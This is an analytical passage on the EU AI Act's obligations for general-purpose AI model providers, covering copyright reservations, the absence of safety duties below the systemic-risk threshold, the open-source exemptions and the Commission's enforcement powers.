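
Bruegel points out that the duty also does not cover pages that a model retrieves to answer a question, because the Act's copyright provisions concern training. For a newspaper that depends on visits to its website, retrieval may do more damage than training.

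Rightsholders also have few ways to check whether a developer respected their reservations. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers them to the public summary of training data, which does not list individual works.

### Proposals for reform

In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a much stricter rule, under which providers would give an itemised list of the copyright-protected works they used. The photographer could use such a list to check whether her pictures were in the training data. But a provider often cannot tell who owns a picture it found online, or whether copyright protects it, so a complete list may be impossible for data from the open web. A searchable index of web addresses would be easier to produce and would serve much of the same purpose.

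The European Commission then ran a consultation from 29 September to 3 November 2026. It asked whether the EU should strengthen its copyright framework with further measures (European Commission, *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, 2026). The use of protected works in AI was one of four topics, alongside online piracy of live events, payments to musicians and scientific research.

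Much of the debate is about whether to keep the system of reservations. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, defends it as a compromise in which developers need no licence for most works but rightsholders can still refuse. Biga wants standard machine-readable signals so that both sides know which refusals are valid. Bruegel would instead let developers learn from all legally accessible content, with copyright restricting only what models produce. That would simplify compliance, but the photographer would lose her power to refuse, and an image generator could compete with her without reproducing any of her pictures.

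Creative Commons suggests a levy that would fund open sources of information but give individual authors no right to payment. This would avoid the cost of negotiating with millions of rightsholders, which Bruegel considers the main obstacle to licensing.

### Is the burden heaviest for small developers?

Copyright compliance has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for small companies. Developers of any size must configure their crawlers, keep records and answer complaints. De Champris warns that requiring several new protocols would raise these costs. When rightsholders reserve their works, a large company can buy licences or train on data from its own products, while a start-up may have to do without.

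The usual reply is that the duty is flexible and its basic steps cost little. Recital 109 of the Act calls for compliance to be proportionate to the type of provider, with simpler methods for smaller companies. Common crawling software can already follow robots.txt, and a developer needs no licence for works whose rightsholders have not reserved their rights. A publicly funded team can also do more than the Code requires. For its open model Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative removed pages from existing web collections if their websites had later opted out through robots.txt.

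This reply is convincing about the cost of the present duty, but less so about access to data. As more websites reserve their rights, everyone has less free training material, and only companies with money can replace it. A duty to itemise works would cost much more to comply with, and a small developer that relies on public collections would depend on whoever compiled them for the information.

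## Do safety duties apply to ordinary general-purpose models?

Safety duties do not apply to ordinary general-purpose models, meaning those outside the systemic-risk tier. Their providers must document their testing and the results, but Article 53 does not require them to run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, also called red teaming), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents or secure the model against theft. Article 55 imposes those duties only on providers of models in the systemic-risk tier.

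### The four duties in Article 55

The table sets the duties in Osborne Clarke's text of Article 55(1) beside what an ordinary provider owes.

| Subject | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests | Must document its testing and results, but Article 53 prescribes no tests |
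| Risks | Must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | May leave a known risk in place |
| Serious incidents | Must track them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures | Has no duty to track or report them |
| Cybersecurity | Must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on | Has no duty to protect either |

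Article 53 lists "the results of its evaluation" among the contents of the technical file but does not expressly require the provider to evaluate the model, whereas Article 55 does. This suggests that lawmakers left testing optional for ordinary models. In practice, a provider could hardly skip testing altogether, because it must give downstream companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But it could meet that duty with routine performance tests, without checking whether the model helps people make weapons.

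The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If a chatbot built on an ordinary model helped someone poison a water supply, the model's provider would not have to tell the AI Office. The provider also would not have to report that thieves had copied the model from its servers.

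The duties also begin at different times. The European Commission considers a model's life to start with its main training run, and expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks from then on. Providers of other general-purpose models don't need to have their documentation ready until release.

Providers of ordinary models can take on safety commitments voluntarily. Article 56(7) lets them adhere only to the parts of the Code of Practice that concern Article 53, or declare that they want to join the full Code, including its safety and security chapter.

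### How can an ordinary model enter the higher tier?

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, require at least a simple majority for an alert.

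Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. They cover the model's technical features, such as parameters, training data, compute and types of input and output; its capabilities, including test results, autonomy and the tools it can use; and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a small but popular model could qualify.

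A dangerous model does not automatically qualify as a model with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. A model released today that is only as capable as the best models of 2023 may therefore not qualify, even if it can give the same dangerous help that caused concern then. The Commission could still classify the model as having systemic risk based on its impact, but it would have to explain how a risk that weaker models also pose is specific to high-impact capabilities.

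Designation is also discretionary. The Commission gave more detailed designation criteria a low priority for 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still use the criteria already in Annex XIII.

### Which rules bind the products built on the model?

Other parts of the Act, which cover particular uses and harms, require safety measures from companies that build products on an ordinary model, but not from the model's provider as such.

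The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to any AI system, however little compute its model used. They cover, for example, manipulation that causes significant harm and certain kinds of social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 they have also covered systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to produce such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material from it without significant technical changes.

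The second part of this ban works like a safety duty because the developer of an image app has to anticipate misuse, install safeguards and correct reported problems. But the ban applies to AI systems, so a company that supplies only the underlying image model, with no user interface, seems to fall outside it. Its customers will probably still demand a model that they can make safe.

The requirements for high-risk systems are broader and will apply to the recruitment firm from December 2027. But a general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so most of these requirements will not apply to it.

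Article 50 also requires companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Labels may limit deception, but they don't stop a chatbot from giving accurate instructions for making a poison.

### A case just below the threshold

A hypothetical language model has 133 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, training took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 80 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and four-fifths of the threshold for systemic risk. Three months after release, university researchers find that the model gives people with no scientific training workable instructions for making a toxic gas.

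| Stage | Who | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Provider | Must estimate the compute and keep monitoring it, but need not notify the Commission |
| Release | Provider | Must meet the baseline duties, which do not include adversarial tests |
| Discovery | Provider | Must keep its documentation up to date, and arguably tell downstream companies about the problem, but need not fix it or report it to the AI Office |
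| After the discovery | Scientific panel | May send the AI Office a reasoned alert |
| After the discovery | Commission | May designate the model, with no deadline for deciding |
| Designation | Provider | Must comply with Article 55 from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision |
| Six months after designation | Provider | May ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons |

Between the discovery and the designation, nobody has a clear duty under the Act to make the model safer. If training the model had taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider would have had to notify the Commission, test the model adversarially and address systemic risks before release.

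Further training could change this result, because the provider must count compute throughout the model's life. If the provider used more than another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model, it would cross the threshold and the provider would have to notify the Commission. The model may also be over the threshold already, because the estimate has a permitted margin of 30 percent and the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

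The model could also belong in the higher tier because of its capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model that matches the most advanced ones has systemic risk whatever its compute, and its provider has the safety duties from the moment it matches them. The provider may not realise this, because the European Commission has left the methods for measuring such capabilities to later legislation and for now treats compute as the main trigger for notification.

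A company that runs a general chatbot on an ordinary general-purpose model also has few duties under the Act. Article 82 lets a national authority order the provider of a high-risk system to remove a danger even if the system complies with the Act, but this power does not cover other systems. EU product safety and consumer protection laws may require more.

The Commission can act urgently to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) first requires a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and a provider with complete documents may not have broken it. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate". The article does not expressly limit this power to models with systemic risk, so it might offer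 a quicker route.

### The argument for a safety minimum

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, criticised the two-tier arrangement within days of the political agreement on the Act. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he called the baseline "extremely toothless" because it covered only transparency and copyright. The European Parliament had earlier proposed safety duties for all foundation models.

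Hacker wanted three more duties for every provider: adequate cybersecurity, red teaming, and a system for preventing illegal output such as hate speech. This system would borrow from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. People could report illegal content for the provider to deal with, and recognised organisations could act as "trusted flaggers". Hacker also proposed lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, which would move the model in the example above into the higher tier.

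The case for a safety minimum depends on three premises: some flaws are cheapest to fix in the model itself, downstream firms cannot fix them, and smaller models can cause serious harm.

### Is it cheapest to fix flaws at the source?

Hacker's *What’s Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 13 December 2023) argues that it is better to fix an error once in the model than a thousand times in deployment. This is the least-cost avoider principle from law and economics, which holds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

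Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would spend €500,000 to remove its model's ability to give instructions for making poisons, while each downstream company would spend €5,000 on its own filter. The developer's fix is cheaper if more than 100 companies use the model. With 1,000 companies, the separate filters would cost €5 million, and some would probably be badly made.

The premise is sound for flaws that matter in almost every product, but weaker for flaws whose importance depends on the product. For example, a tendency to misjudge CVs by second-language writers is serious in a recruitment tool but irrelevant in a recipe program, so the recruitment firm may be better placed to define the problem and test for it.

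### Can downstream firms fix the model themselves?

Downstream firms can often reduce a danger without modifying the model, by filtering prompts and responses, limiting the product to one task, or choosing another supplier. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim.

It holds much better for two kinds of flaw. One is a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted in the training data or the model file. A customer would not know what to look for, and Annex XII does not entitle the customer to the developer's security information. Hacker warns that weak cybersecurity at the source can spread this way to many applications.

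Criminals can also exploit some flaws by using the model directly. Someone who wants to make a poison will not choose a carefully filtered product such as a recruitment tool. If the developer offers access to the model itself, that person can use it without any downstream firm having a chance to intervene. The developer is also the only one who can protect its own servers against theft.

### Can smaller models cause serious harm?

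In 2023, Hacker named GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard as examples of risky smaller models and placed them at around 10²⁴ FLOP. He pointed to experiments in which models produced illegal content and to a warning from the Dutch cyber security centre about malware and biological and chemical terrorism. But he described no attack in which such a model had helped, so his case for the most serious harms rested mostly on prediction.

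He had better evidence that smaller models were catching up. Two days after the political agreement, the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which matched or beat the much larger GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks.

Research from 2025 supports the same conclusion. In Burden and colleagues' tests of generality, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released in January 2025 scored almost as high as Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta had released six months earlier, in July 2024. By the Commission's formula, a model with 405 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4 trillion training tokens, within the range that developers commonly use. A model with 7 billion would need about 240 trillion, more than six times the number used for any model in the guidelines' annex. Two models on opposite sides of the threshold can therefore have nearly the same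 general ability.

The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's ability. Models distilled from R1 reason at length before they answer, which helps on test questions but uses more computation each time. More importantly, the tests measured comprehension and reasoning, not the ability to assist an attack. A small model can store fewer specialised facts, and those may matter more for making a chemical weapon than for solving a logic problem. Access to a search engine could make up for some of the difference.

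Improvements after the main training run add to the uncertainty. If they are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the model in the example could perform like one trained with between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger models benefit from the same techniques, so the smaller model may still lag behind them, but how much it helps a criminal depends on its own capabilities rather than its rank.

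A model far from the frontier can still cause some harms. Fake sexual images can do lasting damage to the person they depict, and a model needs no advanced reasoning to produce them. EU lawmakers accepted this in 2026 when they banned systems that make such images and set no compute threshold for the ban.

The third premise is therefore well supported for harms such as sexual deepfakes. It is plausible for mass-casualty attacks, and more so than in 2023, but tests of general ability cannot establish it. Establishing it would require testing smaller models for dangerous abilities, which their providers have no duty to do.

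### What would a safety minimum cost small developers?

Hacker anticipated the objection that safety duties would burden small developers most. He cited a study, published by the non-profit The Future Society, that estimated compliance costs at roughly 1 percent of total development costs for models of around 10²⁴ FLOP. He concluded that smaller European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford to comply.

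The estimate does not apply to much smaller models, because part of the cost of testing is fixed. Suppose a competent round of adversarial testing costs $50,000. At Erben and colleagues' rate for computation, that is less than 1 percent of the computing cost for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7 percent at 10²⁴ and more than 70 percent at 10²³. Including the cost of staff and failed experiments would lower these percentages, but they would still be higher for smaller models.

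The objection is therefore serious for developers near the bottom of the range but weak for those near the top. A minimum could reflect this by, for example, having the smallest developers run a free set of automated tests and those approaching 10²⁵ FLOP pay for experts. Annex XI sets a precedent for such scaling by letting providers adapt their documentation to a model's size and risk profile.

### Does the harm depend on the use?

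Another objection is that the Act usually regulates AI according to how people use it. A developer cannot foresee every product built on its model, and safeguards that suit one use can obstruct another. For example, a cautious model would refuse some questions that chemistry teachers and security researchers have good reasons to ask.

This is a good reason not to make every developer test for every possible harm. It is less persuasive for the few abilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. It also has little relevance to cybersecurity, since protecting a model from theft does not limit what legitimate customers can do with it.

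The objection applies more strongly to Hacker's proposal on illegal output. He wanted providers to ensure that generated content obeys the laws of each member state where people can access the model. Whether a sentence is unlawful can depend on who publishes it and why, so the company that runs the finished product will often be better able to judge.

### Is designation enough?

Defenders of the present system can argue that it already provides for exceptions. Most small models are probably harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous one and impose the full safety duties on it without burdening every other developer. Designation can also address dangers that a list of compulsory tests would miss because nobody foresaw them when drafting it.

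The weakness of designation is that somebody has to discover the danger first. Providers of ordinary models do not have to look for it, report it or tell the Commission that their model exists. The Commission therefore depends on outside researchers, customers, the scientific panel and its own staff to find it. In the example, researchers found the problem three months after release. If the developer had let people download the model, the Commission could not have recalled those copies by designating it.

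The AI Office also focuses mainly on the most advanced models. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes continuing technical dialogues with providers of these models. This is a sensible use of limited staff if those models pose the greatest dangers, but it makes the AI Office less likely to notice a problem in an ordinary model.

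Designation would matter more if the EU raised the threshold. The safety chapter of the Code was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in the higher tier, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. If the Commission adopted the 10²⁶ FLOP that Erben and colleagues recommend, all four safety duties would cease to apply to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP unless it matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it. Hacker's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP would instead lower the threshold.

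These objections are stronger against extending all of Article 55 to every model than against a narrow minimum. Lawmakers could, for example, require providers to tell the AI Office when they learn that their model has caused a serious incident or gives dangerous help. This would place almost no burden on a small developer until something went wrong, and it would give the Commission the information it needs to designate models as having systemic risk. On its own, though, the duty would give developers a reason not to look for problems, so lawmakers would probably have to combine it with a short list of compulsory tests.

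## What are open-source providers excused from?

A provider that releases its model as open source has fewer duties if the model is below the systemic-risk tier. Article 53(2) exempts it from keeping the technical file for authorities and from supplying documentation to downstream providers. Article 54(6) exempts it from appointing a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy, publish a training-data summary and cooperate with the authorities.

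The exemption ends if the model enters the systemic-risk tier. If an American non-profit releases an open model and the Commission later designates it as having systemic risk, the non-profit must write the documents it had been free to skip, appoint a representative and take on the safety duties of Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, openness is not enough to excuse the provider of such a model. In August 2025, no open-source models were in that tier, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues, 2025), a guide by researchers at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation.

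### The conditions

The European Commission regards a licence as free and open-source only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. People must be able to obtain the model without paying, although the provider may verify their identity for security reasons if this does not unfairly exclude anyone, for example because of their country of origin. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share adapted versions on the same terms. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes that a licence also qualifies if it lets others release modified versions on proprietary terms.

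The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into an AI system. Downstream companies lose their right to the Annex XII documentation, but they should find much of the same information in what the provider has published.

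The third condition, that the provider must not monetise the model, does not appear in Article 53(2). It comes from the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, which denies the open-source exceptions to components that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised". In the guidelines, the European Commission considers that a provider monetises a model if it:

- lets academics use the model for free but charges companies, or charges for use above a certain scale
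- makes users buy support, training or maintenance to get access
- offers the model only on its own platform, and the platform charges for access or shows paid advertisements
- requires users to hand over personal data for any purpose other than the model's security.

Paid services that are purely optional do not count, even if they include a premium version of the model. Nor do transactions between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

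The guidelines are more generous than Recital 103 to companies that sell support, because the recital includes "technical support or other services" among the forms of monetisation without distinguishing optional purchases from required ones. A provider that sells optional services is therefore relying on the non-binding guidelines over the wording of the recital. The guidelines are stricter on personal data, because the recital also allows its use to improve compatibility and interoperability.

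### Four kinds of release

The table applies the conditions to four models below the systemic-risk tier.

| Release | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two common permissive licences | Probably, if the provider also publishes the required information and does not monetise the model | The licence grants all four rights |
| Weights that anyone may download, but only for research | No | The licence restricts use |
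| Weights that are free for everyone except very large companies | No | The guidelines rule out limits based on the number of users |
| Weights under a permissive licence, with paid hosting from the same company | Probably, if users can download the model and run it elsewhere | Hosting is an optional service, though Recital 103 leaves some doubt |

A model released under a research-only licence loses the exemption, even though lawmakers wanted to encourage research. Osborne and colleagues explain that developers who make models solely for scientific research may be outside the Act altogether. The rule therefore mainly affects companies that let researchers try a model while keeping commercial use for themselves.

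Meta's licence for its Llama models, the best-known licence that restricts very large companies, requires anyone whose Llama-based product becomes highly successful to negotiate a separate licence. Few companies will ever be that successful, but Meta loses the exemption for all users because of the clause. Osborne and colleagues give a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, as an example of a model that is not exempt.

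### Licences that forbid dangerous uses

Licences that are free except for a list of forbidden uses are harder to classify. The European Commission accepts specific safety terms if they address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, are proportionate, and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on using the model to make chemical weapons would probably qualify, but a ban on using it to train competing models probably would not, because it protects the developer's business.

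Such terms are fairly common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and classed the licences of 61.4 percent as permissive. Another 17.8 percent had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and 3.4 percent, all from Google's Gemma family, had a separate use policy. The study found no explicit licence for 15 percent, so those models do not appear to meet even the first condition.

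Chae and colleagues argue that standard open-source licences do not allow limits on use. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a list of forbidden uses beside it, the licence may override the list. To make its safety rules enforceable, the developer would have to write them into its own licence and then risk a dispute over whether each one is proportionate. The exemption therefore gives cautious developers a small incentive to drop such rules.

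### Why did lawmakers make the exception?

*Recital 102* gives two reasons for the exemptions. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already made its model highly transparent. Osborne and colleagues add that some duties would be redundant or impractical for openly shared models. For instance, a developer usually does not know which companies are building on a model that anyone can download, so it could not easily send them updated documents.

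Access to the weights also helps downstream companies in ways that documents cannot. The recruitment firm could run an open model on its own computers, test it on thousands of paired CVs, and retrain it if applicants who write in a second language scored too low. With a closed model, the firm could run the same comparison only through the developer's interface, and might not be able to retrain the model.

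### What do open weights leave out?

The main objection to the transparency argument is that weights don't show how a model was trained. The recruitment firm could measure a bias in the model without learning whether it came from the choice of sources, the filters or a later stage of training. *Open source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

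Lawmakers partly accepted this. Recital 104 acknowledges that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or copyright compliance, and gives this as the reason for keeping the summary and the copyright policy. But these two duties do not cover the design of the training process, the bias checks or the energy consumption, all of which other providers must record for the authorities.

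The missing file also matters for the limits of the exemption. An open-source provider has to know its training compute to be sure that its model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not have to keep the file in which other providers record the figure. The Commission can ask for the figure, but it has less reason to do so if nobody has published the model's compute.

Voluntary documentation fills only part of the gap. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, 99.6 percent had a model card, a page that describes the model, and 75.2 percent had some safety-specific content. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and did not describe how the developer had tested the model. The number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how often the cards used terms related to safety and governance. Keyword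 counts are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that user demand alone does not produce better documentation.

The researchers also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models influenced theirs, for example by generating its training data. The training-data summary should help because it covers synthetic data.

### Do large companies gain from calling their models open?

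In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that a few very large companies were calling their AI open source while restricting its use. In their letter, the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), they singled out Meta's licence for Llama, which also forbids using the models to train other AI systems. They objected that such companies withhold code and information about training data, and asked the Commission to state that the companies' models are not open source under the Act.

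Critics call this practice open-washing. Liesenfeld (2024), in *Open-washing and the EU AI act*, linked it to the Act before the Act became law, but it is less clear whether the Act causes it. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, suggested that the exemption might explain Meta's choice of words, but added another commentator's correction that Meta had misused the term "open source" since at least 2017, when it put a custom licence on its web-programming tool React.

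The size of the incentive depends on what the exemption is worth. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse the choice as a game between a developer and a company that fine-tunes its model. The developer chooses a level of openness, ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public and no restrictions). The regulator sets a threshold, θ, above which the developer is exempt. The developer's cost is:

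cost = α₀ω + cα₁(1 − ω) + p, where p applies only if ω < θ

α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The first term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with openness. The second term is the cost of running the model for customers, where c is the cost per unit of performance. This term falls with openness because users of open models run them themselves. The last term, p, is the cost of the rules that open models are exempt from.

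Because p disappears at the threshold, a developer that would otherwise have chosen slightly less openness may open its model just enough to reach it. The definition of open source can therefore determine how much developers publish. Without regulation, developers of stronger models in this game tend to keep them closed because they can earn enough from subscriptions and licences. The game reduces openness to a single number, so it can show the direction of an incentive better than its size.

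In the EU, p is probably small for a large company. Suppose, using invented figures, that the documentation and a representative would cost Meta €200,000, while its restrictions on Llama protect €50 million in revenue. Meta would do better to keep the restrictions and pay the €200,000. A large company therefore has little reason to open a model fully to gain the exemption. It might still call a restricted model open, hoping that nobody checks.

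The Commission's guidelines, published three months after the letter, make that harder by ruling out limits based on scale and separate commercial licences for particular uses. They do not make disclosure of the training data a condition, although the letter's signatories seem to have wanted this. Kazeeva (2026) argues in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that the Act's lack of a precise definition encourages "openish" AI. She mainly criticises a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but her criticism also applies to models to the extent that the guidelines are not binding. A provider also decides for itself whether it qualifies and does not have to register its claim.

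### What do volunteers still owe?

The opposite complaint is that the exemption gives genuine open-source developers too little. Kazeeva considers the relief very limited and concludes that the Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. The two duties that still apply are arguably the most laborious. The copyright measures in the Code of Practice include safeguards against infringing outputs, which are especially difficult for an open model because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

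Many volunteers will have no duties, however, because the rules cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Osborne and colleagues cite the EU's general guide to product rules, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities normally do not count as commercial, and a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act that treats open-source software similarly if its makers do not monetise it. Neither text settles the meaning of the AI Act, which expressly includes commercial supply "free of charge". Cost will also keep many hobbyists outside the rules, since they could not pay for the computing that a general-purpose model normally takes.

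If courts adopted the Cyber Resilience Act's approach, the exemption would cover few providers. A developer that earned nothing from its model might not be subject to the rules at all, and one that monetised it would lose the exemption. The exemption would mainly benefit companies that give a model away for business reasons, such as attracting customers for optional services.

The training-data summaries for the open models Apertus and SmolLM3 were graded well, which suggests that teams covered by the rules can manage at least that duty. Osborne and colleagues recommend the SmolLM3 summary as an example to follow. But both teams had public funding or a company behind them, so their success is weaker evidence that unpaid volunteers could do the same. Open-source organisations also disagree about how much regulation they want. Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025) supports the model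 rules because they stop large developers from leaving all the checking of their models to smaller developers.

### What do developers on Hugging Face write about the Act?

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so it is a good place to check whether open developers are responding to the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected the site's public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. It searched about 4.2 million repository cards, 1 million discussions and over 70 million commits (records of changes to files) for the Act's name, abbreviation or number.

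Two researchers independently sorted the 3,332 matches into categories, agreed on 96 percent and resolved the rest together. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English. Many came from the letters "AIA", which are also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. Only 0.033 percent of all cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. Of the 1,394 cards, 1,012 were model cards, and 94 percent of those contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or two. Some owners claimed to comply, and others passed the responsibility to users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that such statements focus on who is responsible and rarely explain how anyone complies.

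Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner mistook the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ FLOP for one set by the Act. Fifteen discussions alleged violations, but one user started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of those ten. In another discussion, the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had retired them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act.

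The 0.033 percent figure is not a compliance rate. The 4.2 million cards include datasets and demonstration apps. Many of the models are probably too small or too specialised to be general-purpose, or are light modifications whose makers do not count as providers. A developer can also comply without naming the Act on its card, for example by linking to a training-data summary on its own website. The study excluded private repositories and those that require users to accept terms before downloading.

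Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some developers may not mention the Act because they rely on the open-source exemption, but doubt that all of these developers qualify. An earlier study they cite found that only 37.8 percent of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. Even a valid exemption would not excuse a provider from publishing a training-data summary. To measure compliance, researchers would have to start with open models known to be general-purpose and look for each one's summary, as the AI Accountability Lab has begun to do.

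## How are the duties checked and enforced?

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out most of the enforcement. Outside researchers can point out that a provider has published no training-data summary, for example, but under the Act only the Commission can make it publish one. No authority has to approve a model before release. The provider decides how to meet its duties and must be able to show afterwards that it has met them.

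### Three ways to show compliance

A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a harmonised standard, relying on the Code of Practice, or using other adequate means. Only a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission would have to treat a provider that followed it as compliant with the duties it covers unless the Commission could show otherwise.

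No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk AI systems and, where applicable, for these models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added another request to Article 40, but that request covers only the high-risk requirements and EU product safety laws.

The Code carries less weight. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity. A provider may cite its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find it in breach of Article 53.

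The Omnibus also rewrote Article 56(6), on how the EU assesses codes. Originally, the AI Office assessed them with the AI Board, which has one representative per member state (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission could then approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure on which member states vote. Now the Commission assesses the code itself, takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publishes the result. It can no longer formally approve a code, so member states advise on the Code but will not vote on it.

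Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not amend, still lets the Commission impose binding common rules on all providers if the Code proves inadequate. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in August 2025.

### Who signed the Code, and what did they gain?

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis by a Harvard Kennedy School fellow, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Article 56(7) expressly allows partial adherence only for providers of ordinary models that want to leave out the safety chapter. xAI therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the baseline duties.

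Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in some details. Article 53, for instance, sets no 14-day deadline for answering downstream companies and does not require a contact point for rightsholders' complaints. A company can decline these additions by not signing, but it must still meet the Act's duties. Meta still had to publish a training-data summary for its model Muse Spark, because the template binds non-signatories too.

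Signing the Code mainly affects how the Commission supervises a company. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions a reduced burden and more legal certainty for providers that sign the Code and follow it. According to Christoph, the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

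Signing the Code of Practice is weak evidence of compliance on its own. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed it when they released models in late 2025 without the required summaries.

### From questions to withdrawal

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office says it prefers to start with informal talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", and expects these to continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it has formal powers. If talks fail, it can use its powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101.

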